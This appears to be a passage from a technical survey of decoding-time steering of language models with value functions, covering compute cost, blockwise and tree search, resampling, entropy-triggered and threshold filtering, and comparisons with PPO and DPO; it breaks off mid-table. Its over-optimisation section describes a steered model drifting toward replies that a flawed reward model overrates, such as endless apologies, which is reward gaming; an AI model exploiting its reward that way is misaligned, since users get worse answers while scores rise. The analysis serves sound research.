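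The V-type network scored slightly higher in validation tests on GSM8K, 82.3% to 81.4%. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because it performs more computation per token, although it has slightly fewer parameters. The evidence is weak because they held out only a tenth of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems for validation, so the gap is about seven problems.

### Compute and delay

A network performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it processes. An 8-billion-parameter base model therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token. A 1-billion-parameter Q-type network adds 2 billion, or about 12%. A V-type network of the same size must process all 20 candidates, which adds 40 billion, or 250%. The attention mask reduces the number of passes but not the number of operations.

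| Base model | Value model | Extra compute, Q-type | Extra compute, V-type with 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1B | 12.5% | 250% |
| 70B | 1B | 1.4% | 29% |
| 8B | 8B | 100% | 2,000% |

These figures assume that both networks store their computations for the prefix, and they leave out the cost of attending to it.

The added delay can be much smaller than the added compute. When a GPU generates a single reply, it reads all of a model's weights from memory for every token, which takes far longer than the calculations. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and the value model takes up 2 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second needs 8 milliseconds to read the larger model and 1 millisecond to read the value model. It can score 20 candidates with the same read of the weights, so the V-type network also adds only about 1 millisecond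 per token. But if the GPU is serving many customers at once, it uses each read for many replies, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The extra 250% of compute then reduces the number of replies it can produce.

The Q-type network also saves time because it needs only the prefix and can run at the same time as the base model, while a V-type network can run only after the base model has produced its list of candidates.

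Speculative decoding can reduce the delay further. A small draft model writes, say, four tokens, and the large model computes its probabilities for all four positions in one pass. A randomised test then keeps the drafted tokens up to the first rejection, so that the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. For a steered model, the test has to use the steered probabilities, so a V-type network scores 20 candidates at each of the four positions, or 80 in one pass. This doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, and rejected drafts add to it, but each model reads its weights only once for several tokens. The benefit shrinks as steering gets stronger, because the test then rejects more of an unsteered draft model's tokens.

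### Choosing among blocks

Blockwise selection uses the value once every M tokens. In the version by Mudgal and colleagues, the decoder repeats three steps until the block it keeps ends the reply:

1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each from the base model.
2. Score each extended prefix with the value function.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest value and discard the others.

When the block length M covers the whole reply, this method is best-of-K, with the value function ranking the K samples. At M = 1, it picks the highest-valued of K sampled tokens at every step. The user waits for only M tokens before text starts to appear, so short blocks greatly reduce the wait for a long essay.

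The KL bound for best-of-K applies to each block, so for a reply of L tokens it becomes

KL ≤ ( log K − (K − 1)/K ) · L/M

averaged over prompts. Mudgal and colleagues tested the method with reply length as the reward, which makes scoring exact. Blockwise selection with K = 6 reached very similar lengths and divergence to best-of-50. The bound gives 0.96 nats per block for K = 6 and 2.93 nats for best-of-50, so the two match when a reply has about three blocks. Three rounds of six choices can lead to 216 different replies, but the base model only has to generate the equivalent of six.

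Mudgal and colleagues also found that larger blocks gave better trade-offs between reward and divergence. At least part of this is due to the bound on divergence. For a reply of 96 tokens and K = 6, the bound is 2.9 nats with blocks of 32 tokens, 11.5 with blocks of 8 and 92 with single tokens. They concentrate on divergences below 10 because they see clear signs of overfitting above that. But they plot the bound, not the actual divergence, which probably makes small blocks look worse than they are. If all six sampled tokens are the word "sorry", choosing among them doesn't change the distribution, yet the bound still adds 0.96 nats.

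The value function's training method made a large difference. Blockwise selection matched best-of-K when it used values from CD-Q, which Mudgal and colleagues describe as a stark contrast with CD-FUDGE. Both value functions predict people's preferences less accurately than the reward model they learned from. On pairs of replies from a helpfulness and harmlessness test set, the reward model picked the reply people preferred 70.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for CD-Q and 62.9% for CD-FUDGE. An operator who can wait for complete replies therefore has a reason to score them with the reward model itself.

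Blockwise selection can also require a lot of computation. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, a 1-billion-parameter value model and K = 6, it takes about 108 billion operations for each token of the final reply, compared with 56 billion for V-type reweighting with 20 candidates. It saves computation relative to best-of-K with a much larger K.

### Searching a tree

Blockwise selection keeps only one continuation at each step, so a misleading score can make the decoder discard the block that leads to the best reply. Suppose block A has a value of 0.60 and block B has a value of 0.55. The decoder keeps A, but the best continuation of A has a value of 0.50, while B could have led to one with a value of 0.80. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial replies at each step.

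*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies beam search to long chains of reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers. With a beam width of 2 and a budget of 4, for example, the decoder samples two blocks from each of two partial solutions, scores all four results and keeps the best two. The value model was trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek models. Each token was labelled with the outcome of its trace, which was a correct answer, a wrong answer, or no answer because the trace reached the length limit. A single score for success would give wrong and unfinished traces the same label, although a chain that is going wrong may look different from one that is only too long. The paper suggests using a base model that takes fairly little compute to run and gives varied solutions, some of them correct, such as a distilled version of a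 large reasoning model. Variety matters more here than in ordinary generation because the search can only choose among what the base model samples.

Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations before choosing each token. PPO-MCTS (2023) applies it to models fine-tuned with PPO, guiding the search with PPO's value network, which developers normally discard after training. The method therefore adds decoding-time steering to a fine-tuned model.

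For each token of the reply, the search builds a tree starting from the current prefix. It moves down the tree by choosing tokens that have a high average value or a high probability under the model, and it adds a bonus for tokens it has rarely tried. When it reaches a prefix it hasn't expanded, the value network scores that prefix, and the language model supplies likely next tokens as new branches. The search averages the score into every prefix on the path back to the start. After a set number of these simulations, the decoder picks the next token according to how often the search visited each candidate.

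Looking ahead helps when the value network is wrong about a prefix but right about its continuations. Suppose the network gives "That is your" a value of 0.6 but gives every likely continuation 0.1. Per-token reweighting uses the 0.6, while a search that visits the prefix once and its continuations nine times gets an average of (0.6 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.15. If the network is also wrong about the continuations, looking ahead doesn't help. The search also takes a lot of computation. With 50 simulations, each token of the reply takes about 50 passes through both networks, and the simulations can't all run in parallel because each one depends on earlier results.

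### Resampling partial replies

Unlike the methods described so far, twisted sequential Monte Carlo checks the values against the reward for the finished reply. Zhao and colleagues describe it in their 2024 paper on probabilistic inference in language models. The method generates many partial replies in parallel and uses the values to decide which should get more of the computation. Its twist function ψ(s) predicts the average of exp(r/η) over the base model's continuations of s, which is the same quantity that the exact steering rule needs.

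In the simplest version, the base model extends every partial reply, and each one gets the weight

w = ψ(extended prefix) / ψ(previous prefix)

The program then draws a new set of the same size, choosing partial replies in proportion to their weights. When a reply is finished, exp(r/η), computed from the actual reward, replaces the prediction in the numerator. Multiplying the weights along one reply cancels all the intermediate predictions and leaves exp(r/η)/ψ(prompt), which depends on the actual reward.

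An example shows how this corrects an error. The shop wants a sample of the base model's polite replies, so a finished reply scores 1 if it is polite and 0 if it is rude. The base model opens replies with A or B equally often. Of the replies that open with A, 80% are polite, compared with 40% of those that open with B, so two thirds of the polite replies should open with A. The value function wrongly predicts 20% for A and 80% for B. Per-token reweighting therefore opens with A only 20% of the time, and its later steps don't correct this.

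Suppose 1,000 partial replies are split evenly between the two openings. Resampling by the wrong predictions leaves 200 with A and 800 with B. After the base model finishes them, 160 of the A replies and 320 of the B replies are polite. Each polite reply gets a final weight of 1/0.2 = 5 if it opens with A and 1/0.8 = 1.25 if it opens with B. The weights total 800 for A and 400 for B, so drawing a reply by weight gives A two thirds of the time, which is the correct share.

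The wrong values still wasted computation on the weaker opening. With four partial replies instead of 1,000, the first resampling could easily eliminate every copy of A, and no later weight could bring them back. The correction is therefore reliable only with enough samples, and the number needed depends on how accurate the values are.

One can also combine the two approaches by drawing each token from the reweighted distribution. The weight at each step then becomes

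w = Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · ψ(s followed by z) / ψ(s)

The incremental weight equals 1 when the value function's prediction for a prefix matches its average prediction one token later, so resampling happens mainly where the two disagree. NADO trains the value function to make them match.

### Steering where the model is uncertain

Per-token reweighting normally runs the value model at every step, even when only one next word makes sense. Sparse inference-time alignment (SIA), the method by Hu and colleagues, runs it only when the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold:

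H(s) = −Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · log π_ref(z | s)

In the SIA experiments, the best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 across models and tasks. After "That is", the shop's base model gives its three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.03, so SIA would steer. After "I'm so", nearly all the probability may be on "sorry", in which case the entropy would be low and SIA would not steer.

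Hu and colleagues compared entropy with other triggers for steering. Choosing tokens at random did worst, so the benefit doesn't come just from steering less. Steering only the first few tokens was competitive on harmful requests, where uncertain tokens cluster near the start of the reply, but did poorly on ordinary instructions, where uncertain tokens are more spread out. Triggers based on how far back the model's attention reaches gave less consistent gains. Harmful requests also produce more uncertainty overall, so SIA steers a larger share of tokens on them at the same threshold.

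The table compares steering every token with steering only the uncertain ones. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a reward model not used in training also scored them.

| Base model and prompts | Reward model: every token | Reward model: SIA | GPT-4o: unsteered | GPT-4o: every token | GPT-4o: SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests | 12.86 | 12.66 | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
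| Qwen3 1.7B, instructions | 4.16 | 6.20 | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3 4B, harmful requests | 15.95 | 15.45 | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Qwen3 4B, instructions | 9.70 | 11.07 | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful requests | 1.34 | 0.95 | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | 1.54 | 1.37 | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

On harmful requests, steering every token is very slightly ahead of SIA in five of the six comparisons, so quality is about the same. On instructions, SIA leads in five of six, with a clear margin for the Qwen models. Hu and colleagues attribute this improvement to using the values less often, which limits the damage from noise in them. This may also explain why stronger steering often made replies worse when applied to every token but could help when applied to only some.

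Steering saves compute more consistently than it improves quality. Steering about 20% of tokens usually matched best-of-8. With 10 candidates per steered token and a value model as large as the base model, this adds about two passes per token to the base model's one. Best-of-8 needs eight passes per token to generate the replies and eight more to score them. Steering 20–40% of tokens matched a beam search with a budget of eight blocks of 16 tokens.

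SIA can also improve each sample in best-of-K, so fewer are needed. At matched quality, this cut sampling time from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds for Qwen3 1.7B, from 85.4 to 9.1 for Qwen3 4B, and from 51.5 to 2.7 for Llama 3.2 3B. Memory use roughly doubled because the GPU had to hold the value model too. These timings are for processing one prompt at a time, the setting in which extra arithmetic adds the least delay.

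Entropy measures the base model's uncertainty, which isn't the same as risk. If the base model gave "your" a probability of 95% after "That is", the entropy would be low and SIA would let a rude reply through. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later.

### Filtering out low-value tokens

Value-filtered decoding, by Einbinder and colleagues, uses the value itself as the trigger. The decoder draws a token from the base model and keeps it if the value of the extended prefix is at least c. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none does, it takes the one with the highest value. Apart from that fallback, the result is the base model's distribution with the low-value tokens removed:

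π_c(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) if V(s followed by z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

In the first shop example, with values of 0.6 for "not", 0.1 for "your" and 0.9 for "awful", a threshold of 0.5 removes "your". The other two keep their relative odds, so "not" now has a probability of 0.71 and "awful" 0.29. The chance of a polite reply rises from 0.51 to 0.69, with a divergence of 0.36 nats. This is slightly worse than exponential reweighting at λ = 3, which reached a 0.71 chance with a divergence of 0.27 nats. The filter has the advantage at steps where every candidate passes, because it leaves the base model's distribution unchanged.

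With exact values, Einbinder and colleagues can bound how often the filter disturbs a reply that would have been safe anyway:

share of safe replies disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) · average of (1 − p)/p

where p is the base model's chance of answering the prompt safely, and the average is over prompts that received a safe reply. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the bound is 11% at c = 0.5 and 4.8% at c = 0.3. The proof follows the ratio (1 − V)/V as the base model writes. Among replies that end safely, this ratio stays level on average, starting from (1 − p)/p. The filter steps in only if the ratio climbs above (1 − c)/c, and a quantity that can't be negative and stays level on average rarely climbs far above its starting point.

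Learned values don't satisfy the conditions of the proof, so the operator calibrates the threshold on examples. The base model answers a set of held-out prompts, and the operator keeps the safe replies and records the lowest value each one reached. The operator then sets the threshold to the highest c that would have disturbed no more than about a chosen share α of these replies. The same limit is guaranteed for safe replies to new prompts, provided that the new prompts resemble the held-out ones, even if the value function is poor. A poor value function forces a low threshold, which catches fewer unsafe replies.

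Without steering, 84% of replies were harmless on HH-RLHF, a dataset of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. This is the baseline for comparing different choices of α.

| α | Replies left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57.4 |
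| 0.85 | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 44.7 |

With the strictest limit on interference, the filter brought no measurable gain in safety. At the setting that raised harmlessness to 93.5%, it changed more than half of all replies, while the other steering methods tested changed every reply. The fall in helpfulness looks worse than it is, because Einbinder and colleagues told the judge to count a refusal as unhelpful even when the user had asked for help with a crime. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness comparably to or better than the other methods on two of three datasets, and had no advantage on the third. On all three, its replies stayed closer to the base model's than theirs did.

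Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a threshold withstands errors in the values better than exponential reweighting does, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. When they added random noise to the values, the threshold filter produced more harmless replies than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings. However, the filter already led without noise, and on one dataset noise cut its share of harmless replies from 93.5% to 87.5%, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5%. They had set controlled decoding to λ = 0.2, which can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. Steering that weak has little effect on safety and is little affected by noise in the values.

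The filter adds little computation when it accepts a token. Its value function is a small network of about 34 million parameters that takes the base model's hidden state as input, and the base model has to process an accepted token anyway. Rejected tokens add more work, so generation slows as α rises. The method also suits speculative decoding because the value network can check several drafted tokens at once. The decoder keeps the tokens before the first rejected one and redraws from there, without scoring 20 candidates at every position.

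## How steering goes wrong

Steering fails if the value function mispredicts the reward, or if the reward is a poor measure of quality. A better value function fixes only the first problem. Strong steering can also make text awkward or repetitive, even when the value function's predictions are accurate.

### Inaccurate values

The value functions that Mudgal and colleagues trained were worse than the reward model at picking the reply people preferred. The table gives their accuracy on 1,500 pairs from the training and test sets.

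| Scorer | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| CD-Q | 62.4% | 63.1% |

Guessing would score 50% on the test pairs, and the value functions' advantage over guessing is about three fifths of the reward model's. Some of the gap may arise because the value functions were trained on Reddit conversations, which differ from the test text. The test is also easier than steering in one respect, because the replies are already finished and the value functions don't have to predict how they will continue.

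A learned reward that falls as the steering strength λ rises can be a sign of inaccurate values. With exact soft values, raising λ never lowers the average learned reward. Khanov and colleagues saw their reward fall at high weights. The same reward model did the final scoring, so the fault lay in the scores for unfinished text or in the decoding rule. The remedies are better training data, several rollouts per prompt, and a final check of complete replies with the reward model.

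Fine-tuning on the same reward has this problem only during training. Errors in PPO's value function can make training slower or less stable, but the finished model generates text without using the value function.

### How small errors compound

Suppose errors in the value function make the decoder choose a token that rules out any good reply once in every hundred tokens. A 200-token reply then has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of avoiding all such tokens. At one error per thousand tokens, the chance is 82%.

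Less serious errors also add up over a long text. In an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no *c*. Exact steering would choose evenly between *a* and *b*. If the learned values are correct except that they are 5% too high whenever the last letter is *a*, the steered model still never writes *c*, but it writes *a* with probability 1.05/2.05, or 51.2%. A 200-letter text of only *a*'s is then 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely as one of only *b*'s.

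Texts that extreme are rare, so the overall distortion is smaller. The total variation distance measures it as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of replies. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In this example it is about 0.14 for 200 letters and 0.92 for 20,000, which a long chain of reasoning can reach. The paper proves that, for relative error ε and a length of L tokens, the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√L until it levels off at a constant.

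In another example, the base model writes 0s and 1s at random, and the reward is the share of 1s. The learned value of each prefix is the exact value of that prefix without its last token. Every candidate for the next token therefore gets the same value, and steering has no effect, even though each estimate of the average of exp(r/η) is within a factor of two of the truth. The average reward stays at 0.5, while exact steering would raise it to 0.73.

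Both examples break the consistency condition that NADO trains for, which requires a prefix's value to equal the average value one token later. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that if the values are consistent and all within a fixed factor of the true values, the error in the output doesn't grow with length. Values given by the log-ratio of a tuned model to its untuned version are automatically consistent, which the paper offers as an explanation for earlier evidence that these implicit values guide individual tokens better than separately trained ones.

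A fine-tuned model's probabilities are consistent in the same sense, so it avoids this form of amplification, but its errors in token probabilities can still add up over a long reply.

### Erasing tokens to correct errors

A decoder could avoid these errors by judging only finished replies, but that can take far too many attempts. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study models that must write text satisfying a constraint. They prove that for one task with strings of D binary digits, any algorithm without a process verifier (a scorer for partial text) needs at least 2^(D−1) queries on average, or about 560 trillion for 50 digits. The constraint can be as simple as having an even number of 1s. The task is hard because the algorithm has to find out which of 2^(D−1) possible language models it is working with. The theorem covers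 the worst case, so an ordinary task may be much easier.

A perfect process verifier removes this obstacle, but learned verifiers are imperfect. According to *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Botta and colleagues' theory covers only perfect verifiers. Botta and colleagues also found that backtracking (erasing some tokens and trying again) helped with a trained verifier, but they had to tune when and how often to do it.

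VGB, the method in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, derives the chance of backtracking from the values. It uses the twist function ψ(s) from resampling, which for a yes/no constraint is simply the estimated chance of success. From a prefix s, the program picks one of these moves in proportion to its weight:

- append token z, with weight π_ref(z | s) · ψ(s followed by z)
- delete the last token, with weight ψ(s)

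If the value estimates are exact, the weights for appending add up to ψ(s), so the program is as likely to append as to back out. If ψ(s) is too high compared with the values that follow, the program is more likely to back out.

In the earlier resampling example, 80% of replies that opened with A were polite, but the value function predicted 20%. Of those that opened with B, 40% were polite, but it predicted 80%. VGB therefore chooses B four times as often as A at first. If the later predictions are correct, it then has a 67% chance of deleting B, from 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), and a 20% chance of deleting A.

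Over a long run, these corrections produce exactly the right distribution. The program moves between any prefix and the prefix one token shorter equally often in each direction, at a rate proportional to π_ref · ψ for the longer prefix. A finished reply connects only to the prefix one token shorter, and for that link the program uses the actual exp(r/η) instead of a prediction. The time it spends at each finished reply is therefore proportional to π_ref · exp(r/η), which is π* before rescaling. Errors in the intermediate values affect only how long the process takes.

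The main theorem assumes that the final reward is known exactly and that every intermediate estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For a reply of L tokens, the program takes a number of steps proportional to L²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. It ends on a finished reply with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)L), and the distribution of those finished replies is within total variation distance δ of π*. Rerunning the program until it ends on a finished reply brings the total to roughly L³ steps, though a modified version needs about L². For 200 tokens, L² is 40,000, before multiplying by the theorem's constants, compared with 200 steps for ordinary steering.

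The experiments stop at the first finished reply to save time, although this can bias the output. In one experiment, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. Both VGB and token-by-token steering checked the final reward, so every test case they kept was valid. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for token-by-token steering, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods produced about the same share of distinct test cases, 37.4% and 37.0%.

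### Prefixes unlike the training data

A value function can be very accurate on the base model's text and useless on the steered model's. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* constructs an example. The base model writes 40 random binary digits, and a text is acceptable only if it starts with twenty 0s, which happens about once in a million attempts. Among the acceptable texts, one ending should make up half of the steered model's output. The learned values are exact for the first twenty digits, but after that they are the same for every ending.

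Averaged over the base model's prefixes, the relative error is about one in a million, because the base model almost never reaches the point where the values are wrong. The steered model reaches it every time, and then produces the right ending about once in a million attempts instead of half the time. No algorithm that relies on these values alone can reliably do better, because they contain no information about which ending is right.

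This is a problem for training, because fitting values to the base model's rollouts controls the error on exactly those prefixes. The paper's second theorem about VGB instead requires values to be accurate on average over prefixes drawn from π*, meaning that the ratio of estimated to true value and its inverse both average at most 1 + ε. It doesn't require the exact final reward. Its guarantee is weaker in return: apart from replies that make up a share δ of π*, no reply is more than 48L(1 + ε)²/δ times less likely than it should be. With L = 200, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is 384,000. The theorem rules out losses that grow exponentially with length but guarantees little about any particular reply.

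A low mean squared error in the soft values isn't enough either. The paper proves that even when this error is low on prefixes from both the base model and π*, an algorithm that can't check the final reward can still fail to find much of π*.

The remedy is to collect training data from the steered model, as Q♯ and *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) both do. Han and colleagues' rollout check can detect the failure if an operator runs it on prefixes the steered model wrote.

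PPO and GRPO sample from the model as it changes, so their training text stays close to what the model currently writes. With DPO on a fixed set of pairs, as with a value function trained once, the training text no longer matches the text being generated. All three fine-tuning methods can also lead the model to replies that the reward model scores inaccurately.

### Over-optimisation

As steering gets stronger, true quality often rises at first and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. Suppose 89.9% of the shop's replies have a true quality of 0.5 and 10% have a quality of 1, and the reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 0.1% apologise in every sentence and never deal with the parcel. Their true quality is 0, but the reward model gives them 1.5. With exact soft values, steering has this effect:

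| Steering strength λ | Average learned reward | Average true quality | Share of endless apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.40 | 58% |
| 20 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 99.5% |

At low strength, steering mostly shifts probability from mediocre replies to good ones. At high strength, the exponential weighting favours the highest-scoring reply, which is one the reward model overrates. A more accurate value function wouldn't help, because the values here already predict the learned reward perfectly.

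*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, first released in 2022) studies the pattern in both best-of-K and reinforcement learning.

Best-of-K has the same weakness. In the example, choosing the best of 40 replies gives an average quality of 0.95, because the 40 rarely include an endless apology. With 1,000 replies, the chance of including at least one is 63%, and average quality drops to 0.37. With 8,192 replies, average quality is practically zero.

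Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a theorem. They measure the reward model by ε, the square root of its mean squared error over the base model's replies. In the shop example ε is only 0.047, since the bad scores are so rare. They also choose a target policy to compete with and define its coverage C. This is the average, over the target's replies, of how many times more likely each reply is under the target than under the base model. If the target writes only the good tenth of the base model's replies, in their original proportions, C is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough K, best-of-K falls short of the target by at most about

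C/K + ε√K

ignoring constants and a logarithm. The first term shrinks as more samples make a good reply more likely. The second grows because more samples also turn up more of the reward model's mistakes.

Choosing K to balance the two terms gives a loss proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no choice of K does better. The best loss that any algorithm can guarantee is proportional to ε√C. For ε = 0.01 and a small C, the two losses are roughly 0.046 and 0.01, again ignoring constants. Best-of-K reaches the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if K is well chosen and the target's probability for each reply is at most a modest multiple of the base model's.

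Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the exponential with a straight line. It samples each reply with a probability of

π_ref(y | x) · max( 0, r̂(x, y) − m ) / β

where r̂ is the learned reward, β controls how cautious the method is, and m is the cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to one. The program estimates m from a batch of samples, then draws replies and accepts or rejects each at random according to this formula. The distribution is the best one under a penalty on the χ² divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a reply becomes many times more likely than under the base model.

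In the shop example with β = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.81. About 97% of the replies are good and 3% are endless apologies, so the average quality is 0.97, compared with 0.74 for exponential steering near its best strength. The choice of β still matters, because at 0.0005 or below the method produces only endless apologies. But for a fixed β, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss that holds for any sufficiently large number of samples. With the right β, that bound matches the best possible rate.

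They tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single unsteered answer. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-8,192 | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-8,192 | MMLU: pessimism | MATH: best-of-8,192 | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
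| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, generating 8,192 answers to each GSM8K problem and keeping the top-scoring one was worse than generating one answer. With the Llama reward model, the methods performed almost equally. Many of the other gaps are within the margin of error, which is about 5 points on MMLU and 4 on MATH. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but fixed K, the number of answers generated, at a very high value. A smaller K would probably have avoided some of the losses.

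These experiments select complete answers without using a value function, so the lesson for token-level steering comes from the theory. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the KL-regularised distribution can fail to achieve the best possible rate, whatever the KL weight. Exact steering and KL-regularised fine-tuning both target that distribution, so the problem affects them equally. The χ² penalty can also help with fine-tuning, and an earlier training method, χPO, uses it.

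### Lost fluency and variety

Strong steering can produce unnatural text by overriding the base model's probabilities. At a steering strength of λ = 10, a token whose value is 0.5 higher than another's gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, in relative probability. It can then become the more likely of the two even if the base model gives it only a hundredth of the other's probability. Discarding all but the base model's most probable candidates can limit the damage, as Jin and colleagues suspected.

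A rule that checks only the next token can also force the model into awkward phrasing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* tested this by having a small Qwen model write 32 tokens of English text without the letter "e". The standard method bans every token that contains the letter, so after "on top of", for example, the model can't write "the" and has to continue with something less natural. VGB can go back and choose a different phrase. In this test it used no trained value function, only a fixed guess at the chance that each later token would break the rule. Over a wide range of guesses, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's text as more coherent, and a larger Qwen model gave it a higher probability.

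A decoder that always keeps the highest-valued option loses the most variety, and it can also reduce the reward. In another of the paper's examples, the base model writes 40 random binary digits. A text that opens with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last twenty digits are all 0, and no reward otherwise. A text that opens with 1 always gets about 0.000002, which is twice the average for texts that open with 0. Beam search that ranks partial texts by their exact average reward therefore discards every text that opens with 0, unless it keeps more than half a million partial texts. Sampling texts in proportion to their base probability times their reward gives an average reward of at least a third of the maximum.

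Fine-tuning on the same reward can also reduce fluency and variety if the KL penalty is too small. To detect the problem, an operator can generate several replies to each held-out prompt at increasing values of λ and count how many are distinct. The ILQL model with the best upvote score would fail this test. The average log-probability per token under the unsteered model is a useful second measure. A sharp fall suggests unnatural text, while a sharp rise can mean repetition, as in the fine-tuned topic baseline that Yang and Klein compared with FUDGE.

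## Reward and accuracy compared with fine-tuning

Exact steering and KL-regularised fine-tuning share the same optimum, so a gap between them in a test comes from approximation error, unequal compute or the design of the comparison. Steering has done well in published tests on length, dialogue and summaries, but it usually used more computation per reply, and most of those results come from papers that introduced a steering method. Direct comparisons on mathematics, where reinforcement learning is now a common form of training, are rarer and have mixed results.

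### What makes a comparison fair

For a fair comparison, both methods should optimise the same reward. DPO normally trains on recorded pairs of replies and doesn't use the reward model, so scoring it with that model puts it at a disadvantage. Mudgal and colleagues avoided this by using online DPO, in which the model being trained writes two replies to each prompt, the reward function ranks them, and DPO trains on the ranked pair. A separate judge should also check the replies, because any method can exploit flaws in the reward it optimises.

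Researchers should also compare the methods at the same KL divergence from the base model, since either can usually gain reward by drifting further from it. To do this, they vary the steering strength or the KL weight, plot average reward against divergence, and see which curve is higher.

Two methods can have equal divergence but use different amounts of compute. Suppose half of the shop's replies are polite before fine-tuning and 80% are polite afterwards. Best-of-4 on the original model gives a polite reply 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single reply from the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model also gets four attempts, at least one is polite 99.8% of the time.

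The last requirement is equal effort in choosing settings for each method. Researchers know their own method best, and another method can do worse simply because nobody found the right learning rate for it. Yang and Klein, for example, called the way their fine-tuned topic model combined its inputs ad hoc.

### One value function used in two ways

Snell and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, using one trained ILQL value function both to steer decoding and to fine-tune a model. The task was the dialogue game in which a GPT-2 model asks about a picture and loses points for questions answered "yes" or "no".

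To put the values into the weights, they used advantage-weighted regression (AWR). This is ordinary training on the recorded dialogues, except that each token's loss has a weight that depends on its advantage:

−exp( λ · [Q(s, z) − V(s)] ) · log π(z | s)

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the model that minimises this loss has exactly the next-token probabilities that ILQL's decoding rule computes. Any difference in scores therefore comes from how closely each method approximates those probabilities. Snell and colleagues also tried GOLD, a policy-gradient method that learns from recorded text.

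| Use of the value function | Best score | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at decoding time | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuning with AWR | −5.96 | 2.82 |
| Fine-tuning with GOLD | −7.58 | 0.61 |

Steering's lead over AWR is 0.39, about twice the combined margin of error. This slightly overstates the lead, because Snell and colleagues chose the value function that had worked best for steering, and steering's score of −5.57 came from the Q-values alone. The full decoding rule scored lower, at −5.69.

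AWR's results depended far more on its settings. Snell and colleagues think the weights made the gradients too variable. At λ = 4, a token with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 55 and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.02, so a few tokens can dominate each update. The decoding rule uses the same factors only to rescale one set of probabilities at a time, so a large factor can't disturb what the model has learned about other text.

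GOLD did no better than filtered fine-tuning, which scored −7.48 without a value function. A good value function therefore doesn't guarantee a good fine-tuned model.

### Controlled decoding against PPO, DPO and IPO

Mudgal and colleagues compared controlled decoding with three fine-tuning methods on PaLM 2-XXS: PPO, online DPO and an online version of identity preference optimisation (IPO), which is related to DPO but adds regularisation to stop the model from degenerating. They trained the model several times with each method to cover a range of divergences, and for the length task they also varied the learning rate. A much larger PaLM 2 model judged helpfulness and summaries by comparing each reply with the base model's.

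| Reward | Fine-tuned models | Per-token steering against them | Blockwise CD-Q against them | Blockwise CD-Q against best-of-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | PPO, DPO, IPO | Better | Better | About equal |
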